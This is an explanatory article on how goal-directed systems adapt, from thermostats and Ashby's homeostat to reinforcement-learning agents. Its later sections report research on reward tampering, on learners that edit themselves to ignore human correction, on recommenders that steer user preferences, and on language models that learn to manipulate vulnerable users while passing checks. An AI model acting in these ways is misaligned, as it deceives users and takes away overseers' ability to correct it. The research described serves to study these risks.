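# Adaptation in goal-directed systems: changing the environment or changing the system

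## Goals, feedback and the line between a system and its surroundings

A goal-directed system tends to reach or hold some condition despite disturbances by varying what it does. A thermostat holds a room near a chosen temperature. An animal keeps its blood sugar and body temperature within a narrow range, and a software agent may keep rewriting a program until it passes its tests. When conditions drift away from the goal, such a system can adapt by changing itself or by changing its environment, which here means everything outside its boundary.

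Changing the environment and changing the system are both studied in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), control engineering and the theory of artificial agents. The difference matters most for systems that can rewrite parts of themselves. A thermostat can heat a room without changing its own setting, but a system that alters itself may also change its goal, and may end up in a state that the people responsible for it can no longer repair.

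### Negative feedback

A room thermostat compares the temperature it measures with the temperature someone chose on the dial. Control engineers call the chosen temperature the reference. If r is the reference and T is the measured temperature, the error is e = r − T. When the error is positive, the thermostat turns the heater on. The room warms until the error reaches zero, and the thermostat turns the heater off. It responds the same way to an open window and a cold night, because it reacts to the error and needs no information about its cause.

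This is negative feedback. It is feedback because the heater and the temperature affect each other, and it is negative because the heater's action opposes the error. In positive feedback, part of the output returns with the same sign as the input and adds to it. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) described negative feedback in general terms, as control of an object's behavior by the margin of error between the object and its goal. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the 1943 paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. The predictor did not succeed, but the work led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between an object and its goal.

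A feedback loop works only if it has the right sign, so that its corrections oppose the disturbance. In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) described a thermostat set to 37 °C and a disturbance that pushes it to 40 °C. If the thermostat is sound, an observer can predict that the temperature will stay within certain limits, perhaps 36 °C and 40 °C. If one component is reversed, the only upper limit the observer can state is the melting point of the solder. Ashby concluded that stability is a property of the whole circuit rather than of any part. Even a loop with the right sign can fail if its corrections are too strong. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, and then overshoots by more.

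Scholars disagree about whether feedback is what makes a system goal-directed. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reviews the objection of the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that feedback only makes a process more precise. Mayr thought the essential feature was an evolved program that starts the process and encodes its endpoint. The philosopher Ernest Nagel stayed closer to the cybernetic view. He held that a goal-directed system can reach its goal from several starting points and by several paths, and that it compensates when something knocks it off course. He added a further condition to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Ashby used a broader sense of goal-seeking, in which even a pendulum "seeks" its centre. The thermostat is a convenient example because it meets both Nagel's and Ashby's criteria and anyone can read its reference value on a dial.

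### Adaptation as staying within limits

An animal has no dial that sets its reference, as a machine does. Ashby wanted a definition of adaptive behaviour that an experimenter could apply without guessing at the animal's purposes. He rejected defining behaviour as adaptive when the animal responds "correctly" to a stimulus, because "correctly" would mean only what the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do.

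Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps an animal's essential variables within the limits it needs to live. A man's systolic blood pressure is an essential variable because a fall from 120 mm of mercury to 30 will soon kill him, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one is trivial. An experimenter can tell the two kinds of variable apart by disturbing each and watching whether the disturbance dies away or grows until the animal is very different from what it was.

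Blood sugar regulation is one example. When glucose falls below about 0.07 per cent, adrenaline from the adrenal glands prompts the liver to release stored sugar, and the animal becomes hungry. When glucose rises too high, the pancreas releases more insulin, and the liver and muscles take up glucose. Above about 0.18 per cent, the kidneys also excrete some of it. Ashby applied the same test to learned behaviour. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may paw at it or walk into it, which is not adapted behaviour by the definition. An experienced cat's behaviour is adapted because the cat sits where its skin gets neither too hot nor too cold, and moves when the fire burns up or dies down.

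Ashby admitted that the definition has gaps. It sets aside behaviour that serves offspring or the species. He also asked whether the soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, but did not quite settle the question. He based his argument mainly on simpler creatures. The term also applies to machines if "survive" includes succeeding at the job they were built to do, but then someone has to decide which variables are essential.

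Ashby also noticed that "adaptation" names two different processes. One creates or changes a mechanism, as when a species without a shivering reflex evolves one. The other runs an existing mechanism, as when an animal with the reflex starts to shiver when the air turns cold.

### One cold room and three ways to remove the error

Suppose a room is at 15 °C and its thermostat is set to 20 °C, so the error is 5 degrees. The obvious response is to heat the room, which changes the environment. The temperature T rises to 20 °C and the error falls to zero, while the controller stays the same.

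But perhaps the heater has been running for hours and the room has stuck at 15 °C, because the thermostat cuts the heater off too soon or controls only one of two radiators. Then the system, or a technician, can retune or rewire the controller. The rule that turns error into heat is now different, while the reference is still 20 °C. This is a change to the means. It does nothing for the room by itself, and pays off only through the heating that follows. (Ashby's homeostat, a machine of the 1940s, made changes of this kind to its own wiring.)

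Lowering the setting to 15 °C is also an easier way to remove the error, which immediately becomes 15 − 15 = 0. The heater turns off, and the room stays as cold as before. This change to the goal removes the error without giving anyone the warmer room they wanted.

A monitor that reads only the error cannot distinguish this outcome from success. Detecting the failure requires measuring something whose acceptable limits stay the same when the setting changes, such as the body temperature of the people in the room or the state of the water in the pipes. Ashby's essential variables have fixed limits of this kind. A thermostat has no such check, and will regulate to 15 °C as well as to 20 °C. Ashby printed a trace of a heated bath whose temperature followed the control setting each time the setting moved, up or down.

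Lowering the thermostat's setting is not always a cheat. If the occupants put on sweaters and find 15 °C comfortable, then 20 °C was only a means to comfort, and they have found a less expensive one. The change looks like a new goal for the thermostat, but for the larger system of people and heating it is a new means to the same goal. Nothing in the controller distinguishes this case from one where lowering the setting is a cheat, so someone has to specify which goal is meant and whose it is.

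Psychoanalysts had named the two broad routes before Ashby wrote, calling adaptation *alloplastic* when it changes the outside world and *autoplastic* when it changes the self. In an encyclopedia entry, Wainrib credits Sándor Ferenczi with proposing "autoplastic" in 1919 and says Sigmund Freud adopted the terms in 1924. According to *Uterus Loquitur*, an essay on Ferenczi, however, the distinction passed from Freud to Ferenczi. The third main contributor was Franz Alexander, whose *The Neurotic Character* (1930) is the usual reference.

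### Where the system ends

Both routes depend on a line between the system and everything else, and that line can easily be moved. In the thermostat example, replacing a broken heater changes the environment if the system is only the sensor and the switch, but changes the system if it is the whole heating installation, although the physical repair is the same.

Ashby defined an organism's environment as the variables that affect the organism and the variables that its behaviour affects. This functional definition makes the boundary between organism and environment partly a matter of choice, whereas anatomy places it clearly at the skin. If a mechanic with an artificial arm is repairing an engine, the arm may count as part of the mechanic or as part of the machinery the mechanic is struggling with. A sculptor's chisel can also be classed either way, and so can the bones of the sculptor's arm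 if the subject of study is the nervous system.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns to act so as to collect numerical rewards, a working rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. Sutton and Barto give this rule in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A robot's motors and sensors therefore usually count as environment, although they are inside the robot. The line marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge, since an agent may understand its environment completely and still find the task hard, as a person may with a Rubik's cube. Sutton and Barto also allow the line to be drawn in different places for different purposes. For example, a driver's actions could be defined as pressure on the pedals, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches or choices of destination.

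The same chapter places the calculation of reward outside the agent, even when it physically happens inside the agent's body, on the grounds that the reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. In the cold room, this puts the dial in the environment and assumes that the controller cannot change it at will. That is a sensible convention for stating a learning problem, but whether a given machine can reach its own dial depends on the machine, not the convention.

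*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes four conditions for being an agent: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting one's behaviour to it. The paper argues that an observer can judge each of these, not just the boundary, only after choosing a frame of reference. The goal condition is the most troublesome because any system with outputs fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always drives the room to 20 °C fits the goal of having the room at 20 °C, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. In reinforcement learning, any behaviour is consistent with a reward that is always zero. An observer therefore needs a further principle for deciding which goals to attribute to a system. One candidate, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is how useful the attribution is for explaining what the system does.

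Their argument is philosophical, and they offer no formal proof. In practice, these choices also seem less arbitrary than they claim. An engineer responsible for a heating system has good reasons to draw the boundary around the parts she can inspect and replace. But the argument does rule out moving the boundary halfway through a comparison. Anyone who asks whether a system has changed itself, or kept its goal, needs to use the same boundary and the same description of the goal for both the earlier and the later version. Otherwise, a change of goal can be made to look like a change of means just by describing the system differently.

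Ashby wrote that mechanisms inside the body and mechanisms that rely heavily on the environment are "only the extremes of a continuous series". Many mechanisms that seem internal depend on outside conditions. Sweating cools the body only if the surrounding air is not already saturated with water, and faster breathing clears carbon dioxide from the blood only if the atmosphere contains less than 5 per cent of it. At the other extreme, a thirsty antelope has to search, travel and find a way down to the river, whereas a fish need only swallow.

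This is right about the cases he gives, but the sweating man, the fish and the antelope are all defending fixed limits. The series orders mechanisms by how much of the causal path runs outside the body, and an animal that could relax its own limits would have no place in it. So a vague boundary between system and environment does not make the difference between keeping a goal and changing it equally vague, provided the description of the goal stays fixed.

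### Agents inside the world

Much of the standard theory of rational action avoids the boundary problem by placing the agent outside its world. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call such agents dualistic and give the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. The mathematical counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it could not exist inside any of the environments it considers.

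Emmy, the second character, lives in the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a complete model of it. There is no clear boundary between what she does and what happens to her. She is also made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so she can act on herself as she can on any other object. For example, suppose a program has permission to edit files on the computer where it runs. If one of those files holds the program's own instructions, the program can change them with the same command it uses to edit a report.

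*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes this picture. The environment is a computation general enough to run any algorithm, and the agent is one of the algorithms it runs. Each step of the agent's computation is therefore also a change in the environment's state.

An agent like Emmy can lower the dial as well as heat the room. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant ask how she can be sure that, as she learns and improves herself, she won't change her original goals in ways she would not want. They treat this as one case of a wider problem, in which an agent has to hand its goals on to something more capable than itself, either a separate machine that it builds or its own later self. Their article surveys obstacles and leaves this one open.

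### Policies, goals and repairs

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has seen so far. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heater on below the reference temperature and off above it. A *utility function* is a rule that scores possible histories, and so states formally what an agent is trying to achieve. For the cold room, a utility function might subtract one point per hour for each degree the temperature differs from 20 °C. Ten hours at 15 °C would then score −50. A second function that measures the difference from 15 °C instead would give the same ten hours a score of 0, the best possible result. The theory of goal change depends largely on which of these two functions an agent uses when it decides whether to replace one with the other.

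*Self-modification* is an action by which a system changes its own later policy, learning rule or goal. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) describe it in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* as the ability to alter the components that govern an agent's learning and decisions. The components they list are what the agent can represent, how it updates, which edits to itself it accepts, what it keeps in memory and what it treats as reward. An edit to one component can leave the others unchanged, so a system may change itself extensively and still pursue the same goal.

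*Goal preservation* means that later versions of a system still pursue the goal that the earlier version had. Retuning a thermostat preserves its goal, whereas lowering the setting changes it. A preserved goal can still be a bad one. If an installer sets the dial to 35 °C by mistake and then seals it, the thermostat will keep the room too hot for its occupants.

*Correctability* is the degree to which people can still find and repair a system's faults, including faults in its goal. The sealed thermostat has low correctability because of the same seal that protects its goal. Wang and colleagues make a closely related property, teachability, a condition of safety. They require a self-modifying system to behave acceptably now and remain correctable later. A teachable system can still absorb a correction, but correctability also requires that somebody can notice the fault, which may be harder.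 In their simplest example, a learner receives reward from its task and correction from people, and it edits its own update rule until the weight on correction is close to zero. It keeps improving at the task, and a test of its current behaviour may show nothing wrong.

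## Changing the surroundings to fit the goal

Once built, a house keeps its occupants warm and dry with little effort from them. Ashby used houses and cars to show that his definition of adaptation covers civilised life as well as sweating and shivering. A roof keeps the dryness of the skin more constant. Stoves, and windows that people open in summer and close in winter, keep the air temperature more constant. Glass and lamps keep the light more constant, and the chimney keeps the amount of smoke in the room near zero, the ideal level.

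Ashby then went through a motor-car in the same way. A passenger uses less of the body's food reserves than a walker and chafes the soles of the feet less. Springs, tyres and shock absorbers reduce the stress that a bad road puts on skin and bone. Brakes prevent the far greater stress of a collision, and headlights keep the brightness of the road within narrower limits. For each part, an observer can name an essential variable and check whether its range is narrower with the part than without it. The test is a good one, but Ashby applied it only to the variables that a car improves. A car also exposes its passengers to a risk of serious collision that walkers seldom face.

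Some changes to the surroundings last only while the system maintains them, and others persist. A stove warms a room only while someone feeds it, but a roof stays in place, so the builders' children grow up in a different environment from the one the builders faced. This difference matters for any system that keeps learning or evolving after it changes its surroundings, because lasting changes alter the conditions it adapts to.

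### Niche construction

Biologists call it niche construction when organisms alter their own living conditions, or those of other organisms, in ways that affect survival and reproduction. Beavers do this by building dams. *Adaptation through organism-induced environmental transformations* (Gregorius, 2024) analyses such changes as a feedback system. It uses mappings from states and inputs to outputs, rather than field data, to work out what follows when the organism itself causes some of the inputs.

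Gregorius starts from two functions that an environment has for an organism. The modifying function shapes the traits the organism develops, and the adaptive function determines whether those traits help it survive and reproduce. One factor may serve both functions, but often different factors do. For example, the first frost damages a plant that is still growing, so the date of the frost determines whether the plant's timing is good. Other conditions, perhaps the shortening days, control when the plant stops growing.

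An organism can act on either function. A tree's sunlit leaves change the light that reaches the leaves below, which alters how those lower leaves develop. A beaver's dam instead changes the conditions that the beaver's existing traits have to meet. Most writers on niche construction have this second kind of change in mind.

How long the change lasts matters more. Gregorius divides adaptation into episodes in which the organism shows a trait, the environment tests it, and some correction follows, such as physiological adjustment in an individual or reproduction and death in a population. If the original conditions return after one episode, only the organism's own state carries over. Such a system has the same structure as one that never changes its environment, and it has to alter the conditions again each time. If the altered conditions last longer, they carry over along with the organism's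 state. This helps coordination because the organism and its surroundings already suit each other better when the next episode begins.

The carrying over also causes a problem. In Gregorius's terms, an organism is adapted when the comparison of trait and environment produces no further correction. That can remain true from one episode to the next only if the environment stays the same. An organism that keeps transforming its surroundings keeps replacing the conditions it has just come to fit, so it must eventually stop transforming them if it is to stay adapted. It can still do the work of maintaining them. In a 2022 model by Scheiner and colleagues that Gregorius discusses, the environment reaches a steady state when construction balances decay.

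This conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of adaptedness, so it is not evidence about how often real species have this problem. But it does show that the right thing to check in any system that learns from surroundings it is also changing is whether the changes die away.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A machine-learning system usually receives information about its environment as data, and the standard theory assumes that the system does not affect the source of those data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. It calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic forecast can make the predicted outcome less likely, since drivers who hear that a road is clear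 will fill it.

Economists had encountered the problem much earlier. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast necessarily invalidates it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, at least one possible forecast will still come true after it is published.

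The formal change is small. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use that model. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

In ordinary supervised learning, D does not depend on θ. Here, θ affects both the predictions and the world they are tested on.

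Suppose a video platform forecasts how many minutes people will watch a video, and places videos with high forecasts more prominently. If the forecast for one video is f, its watch time averages 10 + 0.5f. Ten minutes come from the video's own quality, and the rest come from the placement its forecast earns. The platform starts with a forecast of 0 and observes an average of 10. It retrains, forecasts 10 and observes 15. The next forecasts are 15 and 17.5, and each round halves the remaining distance to 20. A forecast of 20 would stay the same after retraining, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

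Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable because the model is the best one for the data that its use generates, so retraining would return the same model. But data from a stable point are of little use for learning anything else. People watch for 20 minutes, as the platform forecast, but no one could tell from the record that the platform caused half of the watching. For this reason, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

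Retraining does not always converge. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In the video example, the response is weak enough if each extra minute of forecast watching adds less than one minute of actual watching. They also gave counterexamples showing that retraining can fail to converge when any one of these conditions is missing. In the simplest failure, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

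Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers the case where the influence is strong. If watch time averages 10 + 2f, where f is the forecast, retraining from 0 gives forecasts of 10, 30 and 70, which keep growing without limit. Hardt adds a penalty on large forecasts, so each retraining minimises the average of (f − y)² + δf², where y is the observed watch time. With δ = 4, the next forecast is (10 + 2f)/5, which gives 2, 2.8 and 3.12 and settles at about 3.3. This forecast is badly wrong, because people then watch for about 16.7 minutes. But the penalty preserves the relative size of the forecasts. If one video has twice the quality of another and the forecast influences both equally, the better video's forecast also settles at twice the other's.

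Hardt also shows how to recover what the feedback hides. In the penalised example, the first forecast rises by 2 and the next by 0.8. Multiplying the ratio of these steps, 0.4, by 1 + δ = 5 gives 2, the strength of the platform's influence. Subtracting the platform's effect then leaves the ten minutes that don't depend on the forecast. The method needs only two rounds of retraining, but it assumes that the influence stays constant during them. The same paper extends the analysis to language models trained partly on text from earlier models, where fresh human text corresponds to the fixed ten minutes.

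### Gaining by steering

In the first video example, the platform influences its viewers but has nothing to gain from doing so. It can gain if some forecasts also make viewers more predictable. Suppose that at a forecast of 20, watch times average 20 with a variance of 25, so the expected squared error is 25. At a forecast of 24, the average is 22, but the more prominent placing makes viewers more alike and lowers the variance to 17. The expected squared error is then 2² + 17 = 21, so the higher forecast scores better even though it is wrong on average.

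Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk into two parts to separate these effects. If φ is the model now in use and θ is the proposed one, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's error on people as they are now, and reducing it is learning. The bracket is the change in error caused by the new model's effect on people, and reducing it is steering. In the example, a forecast of 24 fits present viewers badly, with an error of 4² + 25 = 41. Steering lowers the error by 20, to 21.

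The same result holds without an artificial assumption about variance. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A heavily biased coin is easier to predict than a fair one. With a bias of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.2, the stable forecast is a 75 per cent chance of heads, which matches the coin's actual chance. The forecast with the lowest expected error is about 83 per cent, although the coin then lands heads only about 77 per cent of the time.

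Plain retraining would not find the better score in the video example. It fits the average of the data it has, so from 24 it would go to 22, then 21, and back towards 20. A training method that compares how models perform after people have responded to them can find the better score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested which methods do this. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a learning system's data that the system itself causes. They do not consider such shifts bad in general, since a working collision alarm also changes its own data by preventing crashes. They are concerned about systems that raise their scores by causing such shifts when the designers meant them to do it by predicting better.

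One test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point in the present round and takes a full point off the next. The designers set the agent to maximize reward only in the present round, so it should defect every time. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to improve its later environment.

Ordinary learning algorithms almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often cooperated even though the reward was unchanged, because learners that happened to cooperate scored better and the selection step copied them. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed even without the selection step.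 In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers then simulated a news recommender. Users became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and they used the service more often when it suited them better. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. The experiment shows that a change in training method can increase the drift while the stated objective stays the same. It does not measure what real news feeds do, because Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation.

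The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later benefit from its actions goes to another learner. This brought behavior almost back to normal in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

### When the environment is a person

An AI assistant's environment includes its user, whose approval often supplies the reward. The user's preferences therefore set the assistant's target, much as a dial sets a thermostat's. An assistant that changes those preferences is acting on its environment, but the effect can be the same as turning down the thermostat in a cold room, which lowers the target instead of warming the room.

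Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A standard decision model has states, actions and one fixed reward function. They replace the fixed reward function with a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" of the person. A cognitive state covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it as well as the world.

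In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob does not want this and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later exposure at +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time of each action, the total is positive from the third exposure onwards. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

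Every obvious fix has a drawback. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and the system judges everything by his initial preferences, it will keep him one even if he begins to change his mind. Judging by his final preferences is worse, because manipulation is then optimal even over a single step. Shortening the planning horizon rules out slow manipulation but encourages clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later. A designer could also forbid any influence, defined as a departure from how Bob's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. In most of the examples, doing nothing is then the only permitted policy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious.

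These are toy cases with hand-picked numbers, and they do not prove that no better objective exists. The paper's stronger argument is that reward functions alone do not determine which changes in a person are legitimate, so someone has to decide. The same numbers can also describe a case where the influence seems welcome, and some influence is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

Language models can learn this kind of influence in training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. When only 2 per cent of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so a check on typical users would probably have found nothing wrong.

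Work in 2025 and 2026 has added evidence about real people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) points out that developers usually collect user preferences from single interactions, when AI that seeks a relationship with the user is most appealing. Training on these first impressions would tend to pass over other versions of a model that users might come to like more over time.

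Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI. In two experiments with a final sample of 944, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, including those who had wanted a person. Because the assignment was random, this shift cannot simply reflect who liked AI to begin with. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people had daily conversations over 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

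There is also evidence that people's preferences are stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people the instructions they had written about 22 months earlier for how an AI should behave. About 92 per cent agreed that these still represented their preferences. People may tend to endorse their own words, and general principles are probably more stable than the choice of whom to talk to after a bad day. Still, the result counts against the idea that using AI quickly changes everything people want from it.

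A related problem arises when developers study usage logs to find out what people want. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that repeated choices need not reveal a fixed preference, since a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) adds that a model can change which tasks its users attempt. If so, the logs partly reflect the last model's influence on its users, just as the video platform's observations partly reflected the effects of its own forecast.

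*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping a system's influence on a person's preferences instead of forbidding it. There would be a limit on how far the system may shift those preferences over a given period, and a smaller limit on any single step. This avoids the paralysis that Carroll and colleagues found. But enforcing the cap requires specifying what the person's preferences would otherwise have been, and according to the paper itself, the right baseline varies with culture and stage of life.

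### Changing the reading instead of the room

Someone in a cold room can also hold a candle under the thermostat's sensor. With the dial set to 20 °C, the heater turns off once the sensor reads 20 °C, while the room stays at 15 °C. The goal and the controller are unchanged. The candle changes the environment, but it affects only the measurement.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) draw the same distinction in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, using the example of a chess-playing agent. The agent sends its moves through a text interface and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility at each step is the reward it received. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. An agent that uses this command changes its goal. If it instead alters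 the chessboard program to send a high reward when the agent is losing, its goal is still to receive reward, but the reward signal is false.

Preventing one of these cheats does not prevent the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent will not choose to rewrite its own utility function in a harmful way, but they add in a footnote that the proof does not cover tampering with the chessboard program. The agent's fixed goal gives it a reason to tamper, because a false reward satisfies that goal as well as an earned one. Designers therefore have to change the goal itself. Everitt and colleagues note that a utility function can take account of the agent's actions as well as what it receives, so designers could give a low score to histories in which the agent edits the program. Their description of the forbidden edits would still have to cover ones they had not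 thought of.

Tampering and steering also make the environment less informative in different ways. When a platform steers its viewers, they do watch for longer, so the measurement is accurate, but its cause is easy to misread. After tampering, the measurement no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. If the chess agent's overseers rely on the same chessboard program, they too can no longer see the real state of the game.

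### Changes that nobody can undo

A person could heat the cold room by burning the furniture. The temperature would reach 20 °C, and a utility function that depends only on temperature would assign this outcome the maximum score. No designer can list everything that an agent should leave alone, so researchers have looked for a general penalty on side effects, especially irreversible ones. Some designs for corrigible agents also include low impact as one component.

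Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty called relative reachability in 2018. It compares the present state of the world, s, with a baseline state, b, which may be the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is

d(s, b) = (1/N) Σ max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x)),

where the sum runs over all N possible states x, and R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, from 0 for impossible to 1 for easy. The agent's reward falls by d times a weight that the designer picks. Suppose that the room has ten possible states, five with the furniture intact and five without it. From the baseline the agent can easily reach all ten. Once the furniture is ash it can reach only five, so d = 5/10 = 0.5. Turning on the heater costs nothing, because the room can cool down again.

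Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses goals in place of states. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, and the method penalises the agent whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them, compared with doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, which discourages the agent from collecting power it does not need. In small simulated worlds, the method produced cautious behaviour even with randomly generated auxiliary goals.

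The main objection to both penalties concerns the baseline. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to stop people from making irreversible changes, such as eating their dinner. Comparing with what would happen if the agent did nothing avoids this, but doing nothing can be harmful. If an agent driving round a bend does nothing, the car crashes, and almost any other damage looks small compared with a crash.

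Even with a good baseline, the designer still has to decide which losses matter. Relative reachability in its basic form counts every lost state equally, so the penalty for burning the furniture depends on how the designer divides the world into states. Weighting the states by importance would help, but the designer would then need much of the knowledge of human values that the penalty was supposed to replace. Choosing a weight for the penalty as a whole raises the same issue. Too small a weight would let the agent burn the furniture, while too large a weight would stop it from building a house, since that requires felling trees and digging up ground.

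## A machine that rewires itself until its goal is met

A thermostat with a reversed connection keeps making its error worse until someone repairs it. The homeostat, a machine that Ashby completed in 1948, could recover from this kind of fault on its own. It switched from one random wiring to another, without diagnosing the fault, until one kept its readings within fixed limits.

### Four magnets and a stepping switch

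The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet turned from its central position, the more current its unit sent to the other three. The current ran through coils in those units and pushed on their magnets. Each magnet's movement therefore affected the other magnets, and their movements in turn affected it.

Each connection had a strength and a polarity, which determined the direction of the push. Battle, in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, gives an equation for the magnets that simplifies, over longer times, to

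dxᵢ/dt = Σ aᵢₖxₖ,

where xᵢ is the deviation of magnet i and aᵢₖ is the signed strength of the connection from unit k to unit i. For a single unit connected to itself, this is just dx/dt = ax. If a is negative, a push dies away and the magnet returns to the centre. If a is positive, the deviation feeds its own growth and the magnet swings out to its stop.

With several units, no connection is right or wrong on its own, because its effect depends on the others. Ashby saw the same difficulty in chewing. A tongue movement that is safe while the jaws are opening is a mistake while they are closing, so nobody could specify how the tongue's nerve cells should behave without knowing what the jaw's nerve cells were doing.

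The homeostat got round this with a second, slower feedback loop. Each unit had a stepping switch with 25 positions, and each position gave the unit's connections different values, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 wirings. A relay moved a unit's switch to its next position only when the unit's magnet had swung about 45 degrees from the centre. A timer allowed a step only every two or three seconds, so that each new wiring had time to take effect.

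A wiring that sends a magnet out to 45 degrees therefore lasts only until the next step, while a wiring that keeps all four magnets inside the limit stays in place because nothing triggers another change. Ashby called this ultrastability. An ultrastable system returns to rest after a push, as any stable system does, but it also replaces its own wiring when that wiring is unstable, and continues until it has a stable one. The search is blind, so each new wiring is on average no better than the last.

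### Reversing the connections

Ashby's simplest experiment used a single unit whose output fed back into its own coil. At first the unit was stable, and when the operator pushed the magnet aside, it returned to the centre. The operator then reversed the polarity of the connection. The magnet swung past its limit, the switch stepped once, and the new position happened to stabilise the unit. After a second reversal, that position no longer worked. This time three positions failed before the fourth brought the magnet back.

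With two units connected to each other, the operator controlled one connection and a switch controlled the other. The operator reversed the first connection twice, and the machine needed one step after the first reversal and three after the second. Before the first reversal, an upward movement of magnet 2 moved magnet 1 up, and afterwards it moved magnet 1 down. The switch had cancelled the operator's reversal by reversing its own connection. The four counts (1, 4, 1 and 3) average 2.25, close to the two expected if each switch position had an even chance of having the right sign.

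A loop of three units shows why the compensation works. At the start, unit 1 moved unit 2 the same way, unit 2 moved unit 3 the same way, and unit 3 moved unit 1 the opposite way. A push on unit 1 therefore came back reversed, as negative feedback requires: (+)(+)(−) = −. When the operator reversed the connection from 2 to 3, the push came back in the same direction, and the magnets ran away: (+)(−)(−) = +. The machine could change only the connection from 1 to 2, because the operator controlled the one from 2 to 3 and the one from 3 to 1 was permanent. It stepped until the connection from 1 to 2 was negative too, which made the product negative again: (−)(−)(−) = −.

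The machine could also adapt to changes that nobody had planned for. After building it, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached a wiring that was stable with the fibre. When the operator removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new wiring depended on the magnets being joined.

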